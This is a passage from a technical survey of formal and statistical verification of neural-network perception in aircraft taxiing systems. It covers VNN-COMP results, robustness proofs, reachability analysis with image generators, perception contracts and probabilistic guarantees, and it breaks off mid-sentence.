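The proof turns 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to choose yes or no for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "a or not b or c". Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 if the choice breaks this condition and 0 otherwise. Inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which mean neither yes nor no. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) detects these, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. All these quantities can be zero at once exactly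 when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that can answer the first question also answers the second.

Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt, any sound and complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

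The difficulty of a proof depends less on the total number of units than on how many can switch, meaning they are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Only those units may need splitting. When the input set is small, most units usually stay in one state. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch, which makes the same requirement harder to prove.

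NP-completeness also places no limit on bound propagation without splitting. That method is fast even on large networks, but it often returns "unknown".

### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verification tools, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the requirement or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets.

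| Problem set (2026) | Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | taxiing controller joined to its image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 | photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
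| VGGNet-16 | photo classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Almost a third of those problems, however, concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 adjustable numbers. The VGGNet-16 result also sounds better than it is, because its requirements start with changes to a single pixel. On 60 problems that the organisers had chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, including many that had defeated α,β-CROWN before, the best tool solved 38.

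Branching accounts for much of this progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without branching. It solved 46% of the main-track problems and 15 of the 60 on the taxiing controller.

A tool with a high score can still give wrong answers. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, but a claim of safety stands unless another tool refutes it. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, got full marks on the taxiing controller even though its claims of safety are unsound according to its own description. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

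The usual remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. The organisers want to require this eventually. It would also make it less important who or what wrote a verifier. Two researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with no recorded errors.

### Few inputs or many pixels

Proofs are most informative for networks with few inputs, because an engineer can then describe whole ranges of situations in ordinary terms. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and choose one of five turn advisories. A requirement can cover every combination of these numbers within given ranges. In the original study, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The requirement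 held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a similar check, made with Marabou, of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that, at the minimum distance, the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder, which was unintended. Both findings are about flying, so a pilot could judge whether the check tested the right requirements.

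Almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, so no comparable statement can be made for images. Researchers instead start from one real image and consider only small changes to it. The network is locally robust at an image x′ if its answer stays the same for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x′ by at most ε. For a network that estimates a distance, "the same" means that the estimate changes by no more than a tolerance δ.

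Making a network locally robust lowers its accuracy. The competition's report gives figures for networks trained to make proofs easier, tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust when colour values could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

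### The Airbus classifier

Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, applied this kind of proof to real aviation images. Airbus had collected video from 400 flights, and the team cut out pictures of objects seen while taxiing. Their network sorts each picture into one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLU units, compared with 32 in the taxiing network, but its input is only 32×32 grey pixels, reduced from 224×224. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%).

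For each of those 1,145 pictures, the team asked Marabou whether three kinds of change could alter the answer:

- noise, where each pixel changes independently by up to ε
- brightness, where all pixels change by the same amount, up to β
- contrast, where each pixel's difference from a fixed mean grows or shrinks by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

Marabou handles noise directly. For brightness, the team added an input b to the network and set every pixel to its original value plus b, so the verifier only had to vary b. They handled contrast similarly, with a single input c. They could combine brightness with noise but not contrast with noise, because that would mean multiplying two unknowns, which such verifiers typically cannot do.

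A question could take up to 6.25 hours, so the team skipped those it could answer from earlier results. If the network withstands a large change, it also withstands a smaller one of the same kind, and a counterexample for a small change also counts for a larger one. This reasoning settled about 60% of the questions without running Marabou.

| Change | Largest size (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Pictures proved robust |
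|---|---|---|
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) |
| Contrast | γ = 0.5 | 839 of 1,145 (73%) |
| Contrast | γ = 0.9 | 241 of 1,145 (21%) |
| Brightness | β = 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) |
| Brightness | β = 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) |
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 (21%) |
| Noise | ε = 0.1 | 14 of 1,097 (1%) |

The brightness and noise figures leave out 48 pictures whose analysis took more than 80 hours. A picture without a proof is not necessarily vulnerable, because some verification queries timed out.

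Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control the light. But a brightness change of 0.05 is itself a noise pattern, one in which every pixel moves by 0.05 in the same direction, so the classifier can never be less sensitive to noise than to a brightness change of the same size. The noise set also contains patterns that no real sensor would produce. The figures therefore do not show that ordinary camera noise is a greater danger than a change in the light.

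The network was a prototype, and Airbus does not plan to use it in products as it stands. The pictures were already centred on an object, so the proofs do not cover finding one in the full camera image.

### Which pixels the estimate depends on

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used a verifier to find which parts of a picture a network relies on. Their tool, VeriX, separates "irrelevant" pixels from those that form the explanation. The irrelevant pixels can all change at once by up to ε without changing the output by more than δ, provided that the other pixels stay fixed.

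VeriX goes through the pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to affect the output least. For each pixel, it uses Marabou to check whether that pixel and all those already in the irrelevant group can change together without moving the output too far. If they can, VeriX adds the pixel to the group. If not, VeriX adds it to the explanation, and Marabou's counterexample shows how changing it can alter the result. VeriX also adds the pixel to the explanation when Marabou gives no answer within 300 seconds. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

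Wu and colleagues trained their own taxiing network to estimate the CTE from greyscale pictures of 27×54 pixels, so each picture required 1,458 questions, one per pixel. With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly traced the centreline and the more distant line at the side. In some pictures they also included an empty area at the bottom centre. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network uses this area to detect whether the centreline is present.

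This is useful evidence that the network bases its estimate on sensible parts of the image. But the proof holds only while the explanation pixels stay fixed, and a change in the light would alter the centreline pixels too. The proof therefore does not establish what Wu and colleagues also suggest, that the estimate would stay acceptable under modest changes such as different brightness in different weather.

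### Robust does not mean correct

A robust network can still be wrong. A classifier that answered "no object" for every picture would be perfectly robust, and a taxiing network that is 2 m wrong on one picture can be provably about 2 m wrong on every similar picture. The Airbus study left out the 197 test pictures that the network had misclassified.

The test can compare the network's output with the true answer instead of with the network's own answer for the unaltered picture. Of the 1,342 Airbus test pictures, 1,103 (82%) were both correctly classified and provably robust to a contrast change of 0.1. This figure is more informative than the 96%, but it still applies only to labelled pictures.

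Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study: Analysis of Autonomous Center Line Tracking Neural Networks*, chose the input set differently. They looked for patterns of on and off units that go with correct or incorrect estimates in an industrial taxiing network, and used these patterns to guarantee consistent behaviour. Each pattern defines a set of pictures by how the network processes them, so the set need not be limited to small changes to one photograph.

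### Pixel changes are not weather

An aircraft's shadow darkens a whole patch of the picture, and rain or a low sun changes much of the scene. A proof that covers changes of up to 5% in every pixel may not cover the shadow that made TaxiNet fail, even though it covers countless patterns that will never occur.

Researchers have responded by describing realistic changes with a few numbers, as Elboher and colleagues did for brightness. One problem set in VNN-COMP 2026 covers camera movements, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. For changes that have no simple formula, another set uses a trained image generator to produce distorted handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. Applying this idea to runway pictures makes it possible to analyse the whole control loop.

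### The proof and the deployed network

Most verification methods treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two computers that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. The verifier also rounds, so its own calculations may be slightly off.

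Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample overrides a proof only if it violates the requirement with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere.

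Rounding errors are usually small, so one can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary. If the required limit is 0.6 and the verifier proves 0.5, the required limit still holds under any rounding error below 0.1. Some tools also round their bounds outwards so that the true value always stays inside them. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third, remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

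Compression is a bigger problem. To fit a network into a small onboard computer, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which produces a different network. Suppose compression changes the weight on x in the first unit of the earlier example from 1 to 1.01. The output at x = 1 is then 0.51, which exceeds the proved limit of 0.5.

The direct solution is to verify the compressed network itself, but that can be difficult. For the competition's traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, the best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any of them safe. An alternative is to prove the requirement for every set of weights within a given range of the originals, which the latest version of the verifier NNV supports for some networks. The proof then covers the compressed network if all its weights fall within that range, although rounding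 during the calculation still requires a separate margin.

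## What can be proved about the whole loop of camera, network and aircraft

The aircraft's path depends on the network's output, the steering law, how the aircraft moves and the pictures the camera takes along the way, so a limit on the network's output alone does not determine the path. Reachability analysis is the usual method for analysing all of these together. It computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from given starting states.

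### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

The aircraft has infinitely many possible states, so the program handles them in groups. Katz and colleagues considered CTEs from −11 to 11 m and heading errors from −30° to 30°, and divided each range into 128 equal parts. This gives 16,384 rectangular cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, the program does the following:

1. A network verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller can command from any state in the cell.
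2. The motion equations turn these extremes into a rectangle that contains every state the aircraft can be in at the next steering update.
3. The program lists all cells that overlap this rectangle as successors of the original cell.

In the cell with a CTE between 2.92 and 3.09 m and a heading error between 0° and 0.47°, perfect estimates would give a steering angle between −2.50° and −2.16°. If the network's errors widened this range to between −3.0° and −1.8° (an invented range), then one second later the heading error would lie between −3.00° and −1.33°, and the CTE between 2.80 and 3.06 m. These ranges overlap two cells in CTE and five in heading error, so the cell has ten successors.

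The rectangle is an overapproximation, so it contains every behaviour the model allows and possibly some impossible ones. For example, one corner combines the largest offset in the cell with the weakest steering, although the steering law turns the wheels further when the offset is larger.

The program can use the lists of successors to work out which starting cells are safe. It marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, then keeps marking cells that have a marked successor until it finds no more. In the model, an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

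The program can also work forwards to find where the aircraft ends up. It begins with the cells that contain the starting states, replaces them with their successors, and repeats. If the set of cells stops changing, it is an invariant set, which the aircraft cannot leave once inside.

### Why some cells stay undecided

An unmarked cell is safe, but a marked cell may be safe too, because the chain of successors that leads off the runway may include a step that the aircraft could never take. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but the program then has more of them to analyse.

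The taxiing loop is a hybrid system, meaning it combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a new steering angle once a second. Exact reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so any program that checks whether such systems can reach an unsafe state will leave some cases undecided or get some wrong.

The proof uses the fact that a hybrid system can act as a computer. A continuous quantity x can represent a whole number n by taking the value 1/2ⁿ. Halving x in a sudden change adds 1 to n, and doubling it subtracts 1. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions are enough to run any computer program, though slowly. Suppose the state in which the program stops is called "unsafe". A method that could always decide whether the system reaches this state could also decide whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

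This argument holds only for unlimited time and precision, so it does not rule out an exact answer about 16 seconds of taxiing. The obstacle there is the amount of computation, because the combinations of on and off units, which can run to billions for a single picture, multiply with each steering update. Practical tools therefore stay sound but leave some cells undecided.

### A generator in place of the camera

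To bound the steering in a cell, the verifier needs a description of the pictures the camera can take there. Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce these pictures. A GAN trains a generator, which produces pictures, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator receives the aircraft's CTE and heading error, so it draws the runway as seen from that position. Two latent inputs account for differences between pictures taken from the same position. These inputs have no fixed meaning, but the team intended them to capture what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as whether a painted dash or a gap is in view.

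The 10,000 training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres along the runway. The team first trained a generator of a standard type, which was too complicated for most verifiers, and then trained a ReLU network with four layers of 256 units to imitate its pictures. They also tried training this small network directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only pictures of the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes.

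The generator's output has the same format as the perception network's input, so the two can form a single network. The combined network has four inputs (CTE, heading error and the two latent inputs) instead of 128 pixels. With so few inputs, branch and bound can find the extreme steering angles to within 0.0001.

In the first results, the generator often produced odd pictures when a latent input was near either end of its range of −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removes 36% of the possible combinations, although the team reports that the generator still covered the training pictures about as well. Leaving out pictures that no camera would take does no harm, but the team narrowed the set of pictures covered by the proof after seeing the verification results, and had to rely on its own judgement of what a runway picture looks like.

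### What Katz and colleagues proved

There are two results, both for the simplified aircraft of the motion equations:

- **Staying on the runway.** From every unmarked cell, the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline. These cells include every offset on the runway, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are near its edge, with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn.
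- **Settling.** From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The two results cover different starting states. The settling result includes an aircraft that starts 10 m from the centreline with its nose pointing 10° outwards. The runway result cannot include this start because, by the motion equations, the aircraft crosses the runway edge by about 0.4 m before it turns back, even with perfect estimates.

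Both results hold for every picture that the restricted generator can produce, in any order, because the latent inputs may change freely from one picture to the next. The proof does not cover any other pictures, even ordinary ones. It has no time limit, but at 5 m/s the aircraft leaves the 200-metre stretch after 40 seconds. The failures that Chakraborty and Bansal found about 110 m and 190 m along the same runway started outside this stretch.

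Katz and colleagues introduced a recall measure for how well the generator covers real pictures. Recall is the share of training pictures that have a generated picture within a chosen distance. For each training picture, a verifier finds the closest picture that the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The generator used in the proof had clearly higher recall than the one that missed the dashes, and even its worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the edge line.

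Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it cannot extend the proof to real pictures. A small distance can still affect the controller. Julian and colleagues used pixel changes to push an aircraft with the same perception network, but a different steering law, off course. Those changes amount to a distance of at most 0.32 per picture. Recall is also calculated only from the training pictures, so a high value provides no evidence about other lighting or another part of the runway.

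### Making the calculation tighter

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* traces the excess in the reachable set to two causes. Within a step, the older method computes the range of steering angles for a whole cell without recording which angle belongs to which position. Between steps, it rounds the result up to whole cells and counts every position in them as reachable.

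To restore the lost connection, the program composes the generator, the perception network and the aircraft's motion into one function from the current state to the next, and analyses that function. The team tried adding the motion equations to the network as an extra layer, but α,β-CROWN's first rough bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent became infinite. They succeeded with nnenum, a verifier that tracks how outputs depend on inputs, after replacing the nonlinear motion equations with linear approximations plus a margin for the error.

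The program reduces the rounding by unrolling the loop, which means joining copies of it end to end. It then calculates two steps at once and rounds the result to cells half as often.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after 1 step | After 2 steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 18 | 55 | 661 | not stated |
| Composition | 13 | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
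| Composition and two-step unrolling | 13 | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final set from the older method is 175% larger than the one from unrolling, although the controller and the pictures are the same. The settling time also depends on the calculation. In this comparison it was 22 seconds with the older method, for which Katz and colleagues had reported 16, and 26 seconds with the two-step method.

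The tighter calculation matters when the margin is small. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starting positions up to 9 m from the line, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. It took 77 times as much computing time as composition alone, or more than five months on a single machine.

The same study analysed an emergency braking system, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The controller estimates the distance from a 32×32 image and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The team divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With composition alone, they could not prove any cell safe, not even one where the car was almost 60 m away and barely moving.

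The rounding causes this. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 cm between updates, but that may take it just into the next cell. The calculation must then allow for the car being anywhere in that cell, including the far end, 60 cm closer to the obstacle. After about 100 updates, or five seconds, the reachable set includes a collision, although the car can have moved at most 1.5 m.

Two-step unrolling proved 384 cells safe, and three-step unrolling proved 2,669. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided. When the team reduced the control rate from 20 to 10 updates a second, failures rose by 1.7%, but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%. The car moves further between updates, so the rounding matters less. The number of cells proved safe is a poor way to compare controllers, because the slower controller was slightly worse but much easier to prove safe.

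### World models

The generator is another source of excess, but a geometric rule can replace it if the scene is simple enough. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes such a rule, a state-to-image mapping that verifiers can bound. For other scenes, researchers have turned to world models, networks that learn to predict what a system's sensors will observe.

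Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent inputs. They argue that these inputs have no physical meaning, so verification has to allow a wide range for them and includes many pictures that the camera would never take. Their model generates exactly one picture for each state. They train it with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller, and with a penalty if the controller would act differently on the generated picture than on the real one.

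They tested the model on a braking system and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on taxiing. Its average squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than a GAN's, and the calculated range of the robustness value ρ was 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

Part of this gain comes from proving something easier. The proof assumes one picture per state, so it doesn't cover variation in the light or dirt on the lens. For taxiing, the state would also have to include the distance along the runway, because a dash and a gap can look quite different from the same CTE and heading. Additional state variables take a lot of computing. With four state variables, Geng and colleagues left 8% of the starting states undecided for the pole and 56% for the braking system after 800 seconds of computing.

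The training method also ties the image model to one controller. When the penalty for actions that differed from the real ones was very large, the pictures became much less accurate while the actions stayed close. Geng and colleagues describe this as fitting the controller rather than the camera, and they used a small penalty to avoid it. If an engineer retrains the perception network, the image model may need retraining too.

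Akinwande and colleagues kept the latent inputs but gave them a physical meaning. In their stochastic world model, the state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent inputs represent conditions such as lighting, which change only the picture's appearance. An engineer can then state which conditions a proof covers, as for an ODD. The researchers trained the model on pictures alone, without using the controller.

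On taxiing pictures not used in its training, the new model's typical pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the similarly sized generator of Katz and colleagues. But Akinwande and colleagues only compared the pictures. They did not use the new model to verify the taxiing loop, and their new proofs concern the braking system.

For each cell, the procedure first looks for a run that ends in a collision. If it finds none, it tries several kinds of proof, from quick bounds to ones that need more computation. The most successful kind calculates one set of states forwards from the starting cell and another backwards from the collision, then checks that the two sets do not overlap. This method gave the proof for 3,774 of the 6,536 cells that the procedure showed to be safe with grey pictures.

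| Pictures and image model | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Three-step unrolling | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, stochastic world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The complete result for grey pictures is due to better verification, since it uses the same GAN as before. It also shows that almost all of the 3,868 previously undecided cells were safe. For colour pictures, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They also replaced the original perception network with a type that is easier to verify. A cell with a failure may still contain safe starting states, because a single collision rules out the whole cell.

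### Perception contracts

A better image model narrows the gap between the proof and the camera, but does not close it. The alternative is to leave pictures out of the proof and reason about the size of the network's errors. A perception contract sets limits on how far the estimates may be from the truth in each state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

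- **Correctness:** the loop is safe with any estimates that stay within the limits.
- **Conformance:** the network's estimates do stay within the limits, in every relevant state and environment.

Correctness involves no pictures and no neural network, so an engineer can check it from the steering law and the motion equations. Suppose the network always overestimates the CTE by 1 m and the heading error by 1°. Once the aircraft has settled, it runs parallel to the line with its wheels straight, so θ and φ are both zero:

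0 = −0.74(p + 1) − 0.44(0 + 1)

p = −1 − 0.44 / 0.74 = −1.59

The aircraft therefore settles 1.59 m from the centreline, outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, although neither error looks alarming. If the errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel and the aircraft settles 0.41 m from the centreline.

In the worst case, constant errors of a metres and b degrees produce an offset of a + 0.59b metres. Under a contract that allows errors of up to 0.8 m and 1°, an aircraft that starts on the line and points along it stays within about 1.4 m of the line. Errors that vary within these limits cannot push the aircraft noticeably further than constant ones, because the loop hardly overshoots.

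The contract gives the team that trains the network a target in metres and degrees. If they retrain the network, the correctness proof still holds, and they only have to check conformance again. But the target can be stricter than necessary. If the network is 3 m wrong on one picture and right on all others, it breaks the contract, but the aircraft strays only about a third of a metre before it corrects its course using the following pictures.

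Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automated the search for such limits. They call the result a safe abstraction of the perception system. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the states into regions, and run the perception system on sample pictures from each.
2. In each region, fit a linear formula that predicts the typical estimate from the true value, so that the limits allow for any consistent bias.
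3. Find the smallest departure from this typical estimate that could make the next state unsafe, and set the limit just below it.
4. Put the limits in place of the perception system, and check the controller's actual code with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs.

Hsieh and colleagues applied this to simulations of a lane-keeping car and of a robot that drives along rows of corn. The resulting system is provably safe, but only when the limits replace the perception system. They then measured how often the perception system's real estimates fell within those limits. More than 90% did under some conditions, but far fewer did in some regions, which they attribute to the strict condition they had imposed on every step.

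### Who guarantees the error bound?

Conformance is as hard to prove as the original problem, because it again concerns every picture that the camera could take. A network verifier could check that the estimates stay within 0.8 m and 1° for every picture from a generator, but this would reintroduce the gap between generated pictures and those from the camera. Hsieh and colleagues test conformance on samples and do not try to prove it formally. They warn that the share of estimates within the limits is not the probability that the system is safe, since the samples may not resemble the conditions in operation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes estimating error bounds from recorded runs and then checking them against the conditions of use.

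The TaxiNet failures that Fremont and colleagues found suggest that conformance is the weak point, because the network's estimates, not the steering law, caused them. A contract would have defined how much error was acceptable in afternoon shadows or at the runway intersection, but someone would still have had to think of testing those cases.

Miao and colleagues used a contract while the system was running. From each estimate, their program works out which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They tested this on a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car in front, in various kinds of weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without it, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that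 the set of possible true states, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the actual one.

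## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Statistical methods measure how often the network is wrong and by how much, then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. They don't require every estimate to stay within the limits of a perception contract. They need no image model, and because they use only the network's outputs, the size of the network doesn't matter. But the probability applies only to conditions like those in which the data was collected.

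### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this idea to Boeing's 24-layer network. They divided its outputs into classes, with five for the offset (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and three for the heading. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it chose each class. The result is a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against estimated ones. This is the one for the heading:

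| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The network correctly classified 96% of headings to the left but only 52% of those to the right, a difference the team suggests may be due to the camera's position.

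The errors in the offset table are more worrying. Of the 398 pictures taken far to the left of the centreline, the network classified 38% as being at the centre and only 25% correctly. It did best on pictures taken on the centreline, probably because most of its training pictures came from there.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities. At each step, the model draws an estimated offset and heading at random, using the probabilities in the rows for the true offset and heading. The controller chooses left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to its next class. The model is a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability that the chain reaches an error state within a given number of steps.

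The probability of exceeding the heading limit within two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft that is on the line and pointing along it goes straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12. In this coarse model, a second turn in the same direction takes the heading past the permitted 35°. After a right turn, the probability of another is 0.037, so the probability of two right turns in a row is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to this, because the network never classified a left heading as right. PRISM does the calculation for 30 steps in less than 0.1 s.

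### Rejecting doubtful pictures

The team also tested a runtime guard, which rejects a picture if the values inside the network match a pattern associated with large errors. They found the patterns by running the network on another 5,554 pictures and comparing the values in three of its later layers with the size of the error. One pattern matched 755 pictures, and the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5° in all of them.

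| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Headings in the correct class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Offsets in the correct class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Average CTE error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Probability of exceeding 35° in two steps (calculated as above) | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The guard more than halves the two-step probability, but it rejected only about a third of the pictures with a misclassified heading (1,143 of 3,333).

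After a rejection, the model takes another picture, and it stops retrying after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of reaching this limit within four steps is around one in a million. Their calculation treats each new picture as an independent draw. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, the shadow will still be there a fraction of a second later, and the guard will probably reject the next picture too.

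### Uncertainty in the measured probabilities

The entries in the table are estimates. If the 7,035 pictures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.675 entry is about 0.66 to 0.69. If many of them are neighbouring frames from the same video, they contain less information and the interval should be wider.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to combine the uncertainties of all the entries into a confidence interval for the final result. FACT could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit, so the longer PRISM calculations have no confidence intervals.

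Even for four steps, the team had to leave out every transition that did not occur in the data. The network classified none of the 2,101 pictures with a left heading as right, but the true probability of that error may be above zero. If it were one in 700, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such error in 2,101 pictures. The team could check the effect of these omissions in only one case, the heading limit over three steps, where it was very small.

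### A proof that covers most of the errors

A confusion matrix counts all errors within a class alike, however large they are. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* keeps the errors in metres and degrees, and its method, RoVer-CoRe, combines statistics with a worst-case proof. The team measured a taxiing network's errors on test pictures from X-Plane and chose bounds that contain a given share of them, called the coverage. They then calculated whether the aircraft could leave the runway within 20 seconds if the worst error within those bounds occurred at every moment.

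An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points along it stays on the runway up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, the proof fails because the worst errors within the bounds drive the aircraft off it. Some other settings of the steering law are safe at that coverage, so engineers can also use the method to choose a better controller.

The bounds must already be wide at this point. The steering law is the one Katz and colleagues used, written in radians, so the formula a + 0.59b from the section on the whole loop applies. For example, constant errors of 5 m and 8.5° together would hold the aircraft 10 m from the line. The network's errors exceeded bounds of roughly this size on about three test pictures in a thousand.

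The coverage refers to single pictures, but a run contains many. At an assumed rate of 15 pictures a second, a 20-second run has 300. If their errors were independent, the probability that at least one lies outside the bounds would be

1 − 0.9968³⁰⁰ = 0.62

The 62% is the share of runs that the proof does not cover, not the share in which the aircraft leaves the runway. Most of the uncovered runs would probably be harmless. An isolated CTE estimate that is 10 m wrong would affect the steering for a fifteenth of a second, turning the aircraft by about half a degree and pushing it less than 10 cm off course.

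But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The shadow that Fremont and colleagues found stays in view for many pictures in a row, and so does a faint stretch of centreline. At one extreme, the errors in a run's 300 pictures are either all outside the bounds or all within them. Only 0.32% of runs then contain an error outside the bounds, but the network is badly wrong throughout those runs. At the other extreme, no run contains more than one such error, and 96% of runs contain one. Coverage is the same in both cases, so engineers can infer little about the risk from it unless they also know how the errors cluster.

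The Markov chain has the same weakness. Suppose the aircraft keeps pointing straight ahead. The chain gives a probability of 0.304⁵, or 0.26%, that five estimates in a row are "left". If a shadow causes the wrong estimates and stays in view for all five pictures, the probability could be close to 30%.

### How many runs a guarantee takes

One way to avoid this problem is to count whole runs instead of pictures. The errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be independent.

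*SAVER* uses a standard inequality to calculate how many runs this takes. An engineer records how far from the line the aircraft ends up in each of N runs, then calculates the share of runs that end within a given distance. With confidence 1 − β, this share differs from the true probability by at most ε, for all distances at once, if

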